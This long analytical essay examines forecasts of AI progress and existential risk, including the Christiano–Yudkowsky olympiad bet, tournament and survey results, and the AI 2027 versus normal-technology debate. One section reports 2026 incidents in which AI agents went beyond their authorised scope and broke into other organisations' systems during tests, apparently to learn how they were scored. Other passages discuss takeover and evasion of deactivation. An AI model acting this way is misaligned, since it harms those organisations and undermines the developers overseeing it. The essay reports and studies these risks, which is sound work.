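Christiano had to define "hardest" in advance. He chose problem 6, but would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging) and problem 6 was algebra. He cared more about the hardest problem than about the medal, because he had a confident intuition that the hardest olympiad problems, especially those that need a one-off idea, are very hard for machines. A contestant can sometimes win gold by solving four of the six problems, and an AI with four yearly attempts might get lucky with an easy set. One commenter would have put a higher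 probability on an AI solving the hardest problem than on it winning gold, because the organisers do not check whether a problem is easy for a computer.

### Gold without the hardest problem

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that experimental language models had solved the first five problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and failed the sixth. This was just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). According to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Three former medallists gave its solutions 35 points out of 42, according to a participant in the discussion thread that Jiang (2025) began, *openai claiming gold medal results*. The IMO itself checked Google's solutions, according to *GDM also claims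 IMO gold medal*.

Problem 6 in 2025 was a combinatorics problem, so neither of Christiano's exceptions applied. It was the question he had in mind, and both systems failed it. The programmer Simon Willison recalls that Google DeepMind had reached silver a year earlier by solving four problems. People first had to translate those problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days. The 2024 systems solved problem 6, but it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under Christiano's rule the problem that counted was problem 3, which they failed.

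Some traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the forecasts, wanted to count a newer model that solved the 2024 problems after that year's contest. Christiano said he would judge by the 2025 contest alone, because he had asked for an AI built before the contest it entered. The market closed on 9 December 2025, and a commenter under his original post reports that it resolved to "yes" with Christiano's confirmation.

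### One bit of evidence

Yudkowsky gave the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio is:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16%, twice Christiano's 8%. Christiano calls this one *bit* of credit for Yudkowsky, since each bit doubles the odds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is about an eighth of a bit. A forecaster gets more credit when a surprising prediction comes true than when a safe one does. Christiano had pointed this out before the contest and invited Yudkowsky to state a higher figure if he wanted more credit, but Yudkowsky stayed at 16%.

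Suppose an observer thinks the risk of catastrophe is 90% if Yudkowsky's picture of AI is right and 20% if Christiano's is, and at first finds the two equally credible. The observer's overall estimate is then 55%. If the gold medal provides one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's picture, doubling its odds, the estimate rises to about 67%.

Even that update is too large, because both men had spent little time on the question and the result mostly tests their quick guesses about competition mathematics. Christiano first wrote that observers should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, but he withdrew this as a recommendation after a commenter called it far too strong. The commenter suggested a factor of about 1.05, which would move the observer in the example only from 55% to about 56%.

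Yudkowsky was also not alone in his prediction about the gold medal. Another commenter said in 2022 that most people who worked in deep learning would put the probability even higher than 16%, and Christiano replied that this made him uneasy about the bet. Many of those people presumably did not share Yudkowsky's fears. The result counts against Christiano's pessimism about machines solving olympiad problems, which an optimist about AI risk could have rejected just as easily.

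Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of *transformative AI* (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. It would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's power, from 30% to perhaps 50%, which would bring him closer to Yudkowsky on their main disagreement. He reasoned that a win would suggest progress depends more on engineering effort and less on steady gains from training larger models. But both 2025 systems were language models, and Google's was a general model adapted for the contest, so it is less clear that his reasoning still applies.

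He expected the result to say little about whether progress is gradual in fields where many companies compete, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, thinks the 2025 contest was not much of a test of AI's mathematical ability either. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. By the time the forecast resolved, one commenter had "lost track" of which models of AI had produced the disagreement.

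### The tournament's questions about AI

The 2022 tournament is a broader test because far more people took part. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
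|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The experts' 8.6% is almost the same as Christiano's, so his doubts were ordinary for the time. Yudkowsky's 16% is seven times the superforecasters' probability, although they could have used several more months of evidence than he had.

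Multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts. The real evidence is much weaker than that because the four results aren't independent. They all depended on how fast language models improved over the same three years, so a person who underestimated that would get all four wrong for the same reason.

Superforecasters had made the same mistake before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a series of benchmark forecasts that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. In the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

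But forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a later group, whose median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. Their only large miss was on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

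### Were the better forecasters more worried?

The superforecasters underestimated AI but were no less accurate than the experts overall, partly because the experts overestimated green technology by more than they did. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The superforecasters' tendency to expect little change probably helped them on green technology and hurt them on AI. The typical member of either group was no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue.

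The organisers had hoped that short-run results would show whose long-run estimates to trust. They compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of several risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. These results therefore give no reason to trust the most accurate quarter of participants more than the others on the probability of extinction.

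This is a weak test of the AI estimates, since accuracy on hydrogen prices counts towards the same score as accuracy on language models. The more worried group did better on the AI questions, and a reader concerned about AI could reasonably look only at those. But those questions bear on how soon AI becomes powerful, and the survey after the tournament showed that the groups disagree more about what happens after that. So even if the superforecasters admitted that they had underestimated the speed of AI progress, their risk estimates would still be well below the experts'.

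More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and the AI experts 9%, though only five of those experts answered. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, also describes a question about the date of "advanced AI", a single system that passes four tests:

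- it can hold up in a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to tell it from a human;
- it answers questions well across many subjects;
- it solves programming problems at the level of a job interview;
- it learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. The superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a date before 2035. Over months of discussion, the spread of the superforecasters' answers to this question shrank by 38%, while the spread among the experts grew by 35%.

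### The evaluators' question in late 2026

The best shared crux in the 2023 study was whether evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. That question has not clearly resolved.

Events in 2026 came close to the subject of the question. AI agents at leading companies acted outside the scope their developers had authorised, and in some cases broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. METR investigated one of these incidents and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. That finding covers what a group of agents did and why, but it is not a conclusion that models can do all three things the question lists. An agent can break into a computer without being able to keep itself running when people try to switch it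 off. The incidents alone do not meet the question's criteria, because it is not established that any evaluator has concluded that models can do all three.

The study's participants might still change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues report that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would affect the skeptics. In the 2026 incidents, AI agents took harmful steps that nobody asked for in order to do well at a task, as the theory predicts. A skeptic could answer that the incidents happened in tests, that companies found and contained them, and that nobody died. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would show which of these considerations matters more to them.

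The concerned group would be reassured if evaluators had still found nothing by 2030. Incidents like those of 2026 make the group harder to reassure, even if no evaluator ever makes the formal finding.

### Experts and superforecasters on timelines

Estimates of when powerful AI will arrive seem to have moved more than estimates of what it will do. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy at non-governmental organisations (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute chose them as the sort of people policymakers would consult.

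In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median probability that this would happen before 2100 was 80%. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

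The superforecasters now expect AGI three years earlier than the experts do. In 2022, they expected "advanced AI" fourteen years later than the experts did. The definitions and many of the participants changed between the two surveys, so comparing them doesn't show how far any individual moved. But the gap changed enough to suggest that superforecasters and experts no longer disagree about timing as much as they did.

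The experts' own dates for AGI also look earlier. The 2026 panel's forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). In the survey after the tournament, which defined AGI differently, the AI experts gave it a 20% chance by 2070. The institute thinks the newer forecasts may also be too cautious, writing in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

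The experts' risk estimates do not show a similar change. Their median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12% in the 2022 tournament and 10% in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which assumed rapid progress by 2030. If fast progress is dangerous, that assumption should raise the estimate, so the similar figures don't suggest that experts have become more alarmed, though the two groups of experts differ.

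### Noah Smith's tenfold revision

The economist Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter *Noahpinion*, made one of the largest public changes of estimate. In December 2025 he said on Liron Shapira's show *Doom Debates* that he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.1%. When he returned a few months later, his estimate was about 10%. Shapira congratulated him and said that such a change was very rare among prominent intellectuals.

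Smith's new figure of 10% covers extinction or the collapse of civilisation. In Shapira's interview, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith says his earlier figure for collapse might have been 1%, so the fair comparison is a rise of about tenfold rather than hundredfold.

Smith had been thinking about a superintelligence with alien goals, and he could not see why it would bother to kill anyone. He still can't, and his estimate for that case is roughly the same. His broader view of the risk changed because he saw what AI agents could do. He now expects AI to develop in three stages, which he calls chatbot, genie and god. A genie is extremely capable and can act alone, but it has no stable aims, so it does what its user wishes. He considers this stage more dangerous than the god stage because some users will wish for terrible things. His main example is someone who uses an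 AI agent to create and release a virus far deadlier than COVID-19.

Smith also mentions the economist Chad Jones, who used to think that the best and worst effects of powerful AI would arrive together and now expects the bad ones first. Smith considers this nearly the same as his own change of view.

Smith's reasons for revising his estimate are clearer than his reasons for choosing the new number. He asked several AI models for their estimates, which began at about 1.5%. He "managed to badger them up" to 10%, but not much higher, by raising one consideration after another. Their answers are poor evidence because he pushed them only upward. He also looked at a 2023 study in which forecasters' answers clustered around 0% and around 10%, and concluded that people should act as if the 10% cluster is right. That is a reason to take precautions against a 10% risk, but not a reason to believe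 the risk is 10%.

Smith's new figure equals the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, but he did not reach it by accepting the argument that worries Yudkowsky or Carlsmith. In his scenario the AI obeys its user, so solving alignment would not remove his main worry, though it would have removed most of the median concerned participant's worry in 2023. Better defences against engineered viruses would reassure him more, as would safeguards that stop an AI from helping to make them. Two people can therefore give the same probability and still disagree about most of what would lower it.

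### Why an incident can lower the estimate

Smith argues in the same interview that incidents of rogue AI lower the probability of doom. He appears to see them as warnings that lead people to act, because the discussion then turns to a society that responds after "growing pains". Shapira's other guests and viewers might well expect such incidents to raise the probability, since a rogue AI is what they fear.

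Both reactions can follow from the same beliefs about AI. An incident is evidence about how likely AI systems are to behave dangerously and about how well people will respond. Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is a 20% chance that AI will attempt something catastrophic and a 50% chance that people would fail to stop it, so each puts the total risk at 10%. After an alarming incident, both raise the first probability to 40%, and they disagree only about how well people will respond.

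| | AI attempts a catastrophe | People fail to stop it | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before the incident | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Anna, after it | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Ben, after it | 40% | 45% | 18% |

Anna expects frightened governments to impose real safeguards, while Ben expects a few weeks of headlines. Because the incident doubled the chance of an attempt, the total risk falls only if the incident also cuts the chance of failure by more than half. Carlsmith and Soares had the same disagreement about whether people would respond to a vivid AI disaster. Participants in the 2023 study split similarly when they imagined an evaluator finding dangerous abilities.

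Smith's view makes the most sense for frightening but small incidents that happen while people can still correct the problem. It is less convincing if incidents become routine, or if the next system is so much more capable that people can't recover from its first serious failure. The response to an incident should also count. A year in which companies and governments added safeguards would support Anna, and one in which they argued and did little would support Ben.

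People can also check their reactions for consistency before anything happens, since their estimates with and without an incident, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to their current estimate. If Anna thought the incident had a 50% chance and would lower her estimate from 10% to 8%, then she should have raised it to 12% when no incident occurred. Ben, whose estimate would rise to 18% after an incident, should have lowered it to 2% without one. So anyone who finds incidents reassuring should become more worried as quiet years pass, because people are getting no practice at responding. If someone would lower their estimate whether or not AI systems misbehave, misbehaviour is not evidence for them, and they should have started with the lower figure.

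## Do the sides differ about AI, about words, or about starting assumptions?

Noah Smith and the median AI researcher give the same probability but fear different things. Two people can also agree about AI and give different probabilities because they mean different things by "doom". Estimates can also differ because one person knows facts or arguments that the other doesn't, or because the two start from different assumptions about how technology and society behave. A shared definition should close a gap caused by wording, and a good explanation should close one caused by a difference in knowledge. Any gap that remains after both probably comes from the assumptions.

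### The same beliefs, reported as 50% and 5%

Suppose Maya and Tom agree about everything to do with AI. They think there is a 50% chance that governments and companies will make a serious effort to restrain it. They put the chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity by 2100 at 10% with such an effort and 50% without one. They think a takeover is equally likely to end in extinction, in a collapse that leaves some survivors, or in people living comfortably but without control. If extinction happens, they think there is a 50% chance that it happens by 2050.

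| Outcome | By when | Assumed response | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 2100 | no serious effort | 50% |
| Loss of control | 2100 | whatever happens | 30% |
| Extinction or collapse | 2100 | whatever happens | 20% |
| Extinction | 2100 | whatever happens | 10% |
| Extinction | 2050 | whatever happens | 5% |

Maya thinks p(doom) means the risk if nobody acts, so she says 50%. Tom thinks it means everyone dying within a few decades, so he says 5%. They would give the same answer to any precise question, yet their odds differ by a factor of 19. In log odds, that is about half the gap between the concerned and skeptical groups at the start of the 2023 study. A listener might conclude that Maya is keener on regulation than Tom, but both think a serious effort would cut the risk by 40 percentage points.

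Paul Christiano's figures show the same effect in one person. In 2023 he told the *Bankless* podcast that there was "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, according to Futurism's *AI Caramba*. He also published a breakdown, diagrammed in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*. He gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a further 7% chance that the human-built systems stay under control but build smarter ones that don't, which makes the total chance of takeover 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, with almost half of that coming from causes other than takeover, such as a more destructive war. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in those ten years, including through mistakes such as a permanent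 dystopia. He added that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another without having learned anything.

Christiano's figures change even more with assumptions about how people respond. He said his 15% would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, and that the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80–90% if the neglect continued indefinitely. He warned that the answer depends heavily on what "no effort" means, since it is hard to separate regulation from measures companies would take anyway. A reader who had put a similar conditional risk above 95% turned out to mean the risk if whatever safeguards people try prove inadequate, which is high nearly by definition. Christiano still thought that his 50% and the reader's 95% reflected a real disagreement about how hard the problem is.

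Wording can therefore explain a tenfold difference between two figures in a newspaper, but not most of the gap in the 2023 study, where the two groups started far apart even though everyone was asked about the same outcome by the same date. Greenblatt objects that the shared definition left out most of the takeover risk he has in mind. That is a reason to ask about more outcomes, but it doesn't show that the two groups were answering different questions.

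### Do skeptics know the arguments?

The sides may also differ because many skeptics have never encountered the arguments for concern. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth worked in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

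Respondents rated their knowledge of eight concepts on a five-point scale. The table shows the share who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

| Machine learning | Unfamiliar | AI safety | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | The alignment problem | 33% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | Instrumental convergence | 63% |
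| Markov random fields | 41% | Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |

*Scalable oversight* means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. *Coherent extrapolated volition* is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The survey's abstract describes them as those who had "heard of" it, which overstates how unfamiliar the term was. More than 40% were also unfamiliar with each of the two most specialised machine learning terms, so the result may partly reflect that few people know specialist vocabulary outside their own area.

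Field also asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements, which he wrote by having the language model Claude pull the main objections out of 42 interviews with AI researchers. Respondents who thought future AI systems will be tools without their own goals tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. Those who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these two views "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

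The two sides are clusters of opinions more than camps of people. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, and they are hard to place in either camp.

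Respondents who knew the safety literature were less likely to hold the "tool" beliefs. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises. The survey can't establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Safety researchers, who read the literature for their jobs, also contribute to the correlation, though there were probably only seven of them, since the group's published averages are all multiples of one-seventh. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine learning, so a skeptic could equally attribute their concern to not knowing how present systems work.

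A reading test in the same survey is better evidence about cause, because chance decided who read what. Each respondent read one of four short texts:

- Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, on alignment;
- the computer scientist Bill Joy on technological dangers in general;
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a *Wired* article that mentions neither AGI nor extinction.

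When respondents rated the statements again afterwards, their ratings trended slightly towards more concern, but Field found no significant effect. Even the scenario and the *Wired* article produced similar responses. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A few minutes of reading also gives people little exposure to the arguments. The skeptics in the 2023 study had far more exposure and could list the best arguments for concern, yet they stayed skeptical. Unfamiliarity therefore does not explain their doubts, though it may explain those of a researcher who has never come across instrumental convergence.

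### An evening at Harvard

A public event in March 2026 changed more minds than Field's reading test did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes how Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the same survey before and after.

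The 89 participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The study reports this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoints of the ranges, which makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 participants chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

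| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who already know an argument can reasonably move less when they hear it again, since they should count the same evidence only once. But if the argument had permanently raised their estimates when they first heard it, they should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. Before the event, however, there was no significant correlation between familiarity and estimated risk, and afterwards the more familiar people gave lower estimates. The effect of a persuasive evening may wear off, or people who read further may also find good objections. A follow-up survey some months later could have tested whether the effect wears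 off. We can learn little from the ten self-described experts, because only two of them changed their answers.

The audience was also self-selected. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. People who choose to spend an evening on this subject may be unusually open to the argument, so the views of a random group of newcomers might have changed less.

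The study also had no control group. It reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real upward tendency, compared with the hypothesis that people were equally likely to move up or down. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the rise, but the ratio doesn't show whether the cause was the arguments, the mood of the room, answering the same question twice in an evening, or a wish to please the speaker. Soares also wrote the study, with one co-author. A second audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject would have helped to rule out some of these other causes.

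The question included the assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". An attendee who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still have a p(doom) of 30%. The event may also have changed how people understood the assumption. Someone who pictured ordinary business competition before the talk might picture an unchecked race to superintelligence after it, and choose a higher range without changing their mind about what will happen. The assumption also makes the Harvard figures hard to compare with the median of 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, in answer to a question without it.

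### What podcast guests take for granted

If neither wording nor knowledge explains most of a gap, the premises people argue from may. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to break down the arguments in 463 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, up to April 2025. The podcast's host interviews AI researchers and executives for hours at a time.

One model cut the transcripts into passages that each covered a single topic. In each later step, two other models worked separately, and the first compared their answers and wrote the final version. The models summarised each passage and turned the summary into a chain of reasoning, with a conclusion, its premises and the links between them. They sorted the premises into five types: current or past facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and moral judgements. If the conclusion did not follow from what the speaker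 had said, the models added the unstated premise that would complete the argument.

This produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. Of these, 82 were about existential risk, including 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic ones. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gave 1,118 pairs, and the models classified 1,072 of them as real disagreements. They then searched for the *root divergence*, the earliest conflict between the two chains that does not depend on any other. For Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, it was whether people can control advanced AI at all. LeCun says designers can control how it behaves, while Yampolskiy says controlling superintelligence is impossible.

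Claims about causes, forecasts and definitions were the root of disagreements more often than their share of the premises would predict. Truong and colleagues found no significant disagreement over moral values. They trace the dispute about existential risk to the general question of whether complex systems do what their designers intend or develop properties that nobody foresaw. The guests' disagreement about jobs was similarly about whether earlier technological change is a guide to the change AI will bring. Truong and colleagues think both disputes are ultimately about how far people can foresee and manage the consequences of what they build. This fits the differences in worldview that the 2023 study found between its two groups.

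Evidence can in principle settle a claim about causes, but a claim as broad as "complex systems surprise their makers" fits almost any evidence. LeCun points to jet engines, which engineers made safe through decades of gradual improvement, while Yampolskiy points to abilities that developers find in their models only after release. Each has chosen a reference class that supports his view, and neither example shows which class superintelligence belongs to.

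The finding about values is weaker than it looks. More than 90% of the moral premises were unstated, so the models supplied them. In Yampolskiy's chain, for example, they added that the destruction of humanity is bad. Hardly anyone would deny that, but people can still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress, or whether a future run by AI could be a good one. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed widely about the last point.

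Truong and colleagues assume only that the guests are trying to be coherent, not that they are sincere. An executive who would accept a small chance of extinction for a large benefit has good reasons not to say so on a popular podcast, so public arguments probably understate differences in values. One host chose all the guests, so they are not a random sample of people with views on AI. A few speakers can also have a large effect on the totals, because each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs.

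The labels are somewhat arbitrary too. The models classified the root divergence between LeCun and Yampolskiy as factual, but "AI behaviour can be controlled through design" is just as much a claim about causes. A version of the analysis that used a different procedure found three roots in the same two interviews: whether AI will advance gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether people's habit of inventing countermeasures helps against a risk that allows no second chance. Those questions would be more useful in a real conversation than the first version's single root. All three are still about how the world works, so the general finding seems more reliable than the exact counts.

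### Common ground between two opposed forecasts

In April 2025, two widely read publications described very different futures. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In November they published eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The signatories include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027*, who had both reviewed Carlsmith's report.

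They began by defining "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. They note that different meanings of the term had caused "substantial confusion". With a shared definition, they could agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it will not be one if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade.

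Neither claim required anyone to change a probability. Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose median dates for strong AGI were 2030 and 2035, can accept the first because they expect the normal period to be short. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the second because they don't expect strong AGI soon, and they say its arrival within a decade would mean their framework had failed. One person who puts the chance of strong AGI within ten years at 60% and another who puts it at 5% could accept both claims and still disagree just as much about how likely the world is to change beyond recognition.

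| Subject | What both sides accept | What stays in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | it probably won't arrive before 2029 | whether it is more likely than not within a decade |
| Benchmarks | AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | how closely test scores track useful work |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | whether developers fix this within about ten years or much later |
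| AI that automates AI research | rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | whether progress would explode or stall for lack of real-world data |
| Alignment | it is unsolved and must not be the only defence | whether other controls would hold against strong AGI |

The remaining points are mostly about policy. Both sides want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also think current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems.

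In several of the shared forecasts, the signatories agree only that something is "possible", or that nobody would be "that surprised" by it. They may have different numbers in mind, as Kent's colleagues did for "serious possibility". The difference is explicit in the forecast about strong AGI, where the *AI 2027* side agrees "only barely" that it will probably not arrive before 2029.

The workshop's failure also shows why events have done so little to settle the argument. If both sides expect AI to beat experts on most tests by 2028, that result would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and wouldn't favor either side. Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same difficulty in 2021.

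This exchange comes closest to separating the three explanations, because the participants shared a definition and knew the field well but still disagreed. One commenter thought the remaining dispute was about what holds AI back. On the *AI 2027* view, the main limit is the ability of AI systems to reason, write code and do research, and once AI can do these things itself, it will overcome the other obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main limits are outside the system, in the need for real-world feedback and the slow pace of adoption. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which compares the two views, has a section on why a "middle ground" between them is hard to find and another on why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand a different one. The joint statement contains claims that each side could accept without giving up its own position, rather than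 a middle ground.

Kapoor and colleagues say they are still working together on measures that would show early which of the two futures is coming. The commenter suggested that such a measure might test whether an AI system could learn to handle complicated travel bookings from ten examples instead of ten thousand. If it could, AI would need much less feedback from the real world than Narayanan and Kapoor assume.

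## Can numbers this far apart guide decisions?

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* side on several policies without agreeing on a probability, and they think governments should likewise make policy without agreeing on one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay for the newsletter now called *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that nobody can justify a particular estimate of extinction risk from AI well enough for a government to act on it. When they republished the essay in autumn 2026, they wrote in a new preface that p(doom) influenced public debate more than ever, although the estimates were no more rigorous than in 2024.

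### Past cases, theory and judgement

A forecaster who wants to convince a skeptic can appeal to past cases, to a reliable theory or to their own good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for forecasts of extinction from AI.

In car insurance, the choice of reference class might change an estimate by 20%, but insurers can still use the estimate to set a price. Political events are harder to match with earlier ones, and human extinction from AI is harder still. People have tried comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons shows the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

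Theory helps astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't cover whether people could control it.

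Forecasters must then rely on their judgement, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave less than a hundredth of that. Narayanan and Kapoor were unimpressed by the participants' written reasons, which they considered the kind of speculation anyone might offer. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

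Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an excellent track record, which might otherwise justify trusting a forecaster who gives no reasons, is almost no evidence of how well that forecaster judges very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. They calculate that showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts from each using a logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

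Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects the comparison a lot. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score. If every question also had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Researchers could therefore learn something about who judges rare events well, but it would still be unclear whether people who forecast earthquakes and bank failures well can also forecast AI well.

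Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a figure near the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that forecasters might underestimate the risk for other reasons, but find those reasons less persuasive. They leave them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI, a rule that may be fair in politics but doesn't affect how large the risk is.

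### What governments owe their citizens

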